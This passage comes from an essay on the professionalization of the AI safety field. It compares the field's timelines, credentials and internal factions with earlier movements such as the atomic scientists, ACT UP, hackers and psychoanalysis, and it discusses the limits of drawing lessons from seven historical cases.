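The campaign against slavery and the slave trade lasted about fifty years, while Christiano talks about the next one to three years. If he is right, some of the processes in these histories are too slow to matter. Later recruits need time to replace founders, and it took decades for psychoanalysis to be harmed by its isolation from universities. Incentives and changes of language can act much faster. About 16 months after founding their Federation, the atomic scientists had nearly given up on international control. ACT UP's self-taught experts had seats on government research committees a little over three years after the group began.

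People who expect human-level AI soon also have a reason to avoid the slower parts of professionalization. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, told Transformer that someone who expects it within two years might feel there was no time to be "standing around writing." For the same reason, a group might skip outside review or hire only people it already knows. If the forecast is wrong, the field will have kept bad habits that it had time to change.

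The field's largest donor is also planning for a longer future. In March 2026 Coefficient Giving's chief executive wrote that its AI giving might not rise dramatically that year, because he would rather help create organizations that could grow in 2027 and 2028. If Christiano is right, some of that growth might come too late. The chief executive also admitted that people who expected powerful AI soon had predicted recent progress better than he had. He was hedging, which is reasonable when nobody knows how soon powerful AI will arrive.

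### No agreed credential

Like AI safety, some earlier fields and movements had no credential of their own. Arms-control experts had degrees in physics or economics but no licence in arms control, and hackers and AIDS activists won authority without any relevant degree. AI safety's selective training programs already serve as an informal substitute for a credential, because an employer who sees one on an application knows that someone in the field has vetted the candidate.

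A formal examination would be difficult to write. An engineering licence certifies that someone has learned methods that work, but Patel reports that Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. An exam on controlling superintelligence would mostly test whether candidates had absorbed their teachers' opinions, as Kirsner said of psychoanalytic training. An exam in narrower skills, such as designing an experiment or testing a model's security, would avoid much of this problem and might also help outsiders without connections get hired.

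### The limits of seven cases

Seven cases are too few to show how often professionalization has a particular effect, even where a case closely resembles AI safety. The movements differed in their opponents, funding, size and period, so almost any difference in outcome has several possible explanations. The cases are also not fully independent. Szilard and Rabinowitch, for example, appear in both the atomic scientists' campaign and the early history of arms control. Most of the events took place in the United States after 1945.

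The cases also have known endings, which makes it easy to pick out early decisions that seem to explain them. An observer in August 1946, when Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, might have called the atomic scientists a model of success. AI safety may be at a similar point, with its most important decision still to come.

Many of these accounts come from people who took part in the events. Harrington defended leaving ACT UP, McCloskey wrote about his own years at the Sierra Club, and L0pht's members told their own story. They knew things no outsider could have known, but they had reputations to protect. Several of the later writers, including Muehlhauser and Heninger, studied the past to find lessons for AI, so they were likely to notice whatever looked like one.

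The largest gap in these histories is that they leave out movements that died without professionalizing. Suppose most volunteer movements collapse within five years because nobody has time for routine work. A movement that hired staff and softened its demands might then have done far better than it would have with volunteers alone, yet its history would look like decline. Muehlhauser's study of cryonics and nanotechnology helps a little, but those fields stayed small rather than vanishing.

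A better study would begin with a list of groups from a single year and follow all of them, whatever became of them. The 738 environmental groups that Andrews and Edwards identified in North Carolina would be a good start. Researchers could find out which ones still exist, which hired staff, and what each asks for now. Until someone does this, individual cases are most useful for disproving sweeping claims. For example, ACT UP's treatment experts kept attacking drug companies after gaining access to them. This disproves the claim that access always silences critics, but we can't infer from it how often critics go quiet.

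### Which case fits which part of the field

The hackers are the closest match for safety researchers inside AI companies. Both groups could fix problems that outsiders could only point out, and both gave up some freedom to embarrass their employers. But a hacker could prove that a flaw was real by breaking into a computer, and there is no equivalent safe demonstration for human extinction. Bioethicists are a better match for company ethics teams, because both advise on products but don't decide whether to release them.

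Policy experts who work on testing standards have most in common with the arms controllers. They mostly accept that powerful AI will exist and try to make the competition less dangerous. They also face the same problem as the arms controllers, that a temporary compromise can become the whole program. Their relations with PauseAI look more like those between Friends of the Earth, which had an organization to protect, and the road protesters at Twyford Down, who had little to lose.

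The self-taught early members of AI safety are best compared with the AIDS activists, who also learned a technical subject because they thought their lives depended on it. Unlike them, the AIDS activists had a visible disease and could bring patients to meetings. The training programs and personal ties through which newcomers enter AI safety resemble those of psychoanalysis only loosely, because a MATS fellow does not have to confess his doubts to someone whose institute will judge him, and he can sometimes show by experiment that his mentor is wrong.

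The atomic scientists of 1945 are the closest parallel to the AI safety field as a whole. They had helped create the danger, they thought they had only a few years to act, and their main proposal needed the agreement of a rival power. But they began their public campaign after Hiroshima had shown what the bomb could do. AI safety advocates are asking for restraint before any comparable disaster, so their success depends much more on whether people believe the field's experts.
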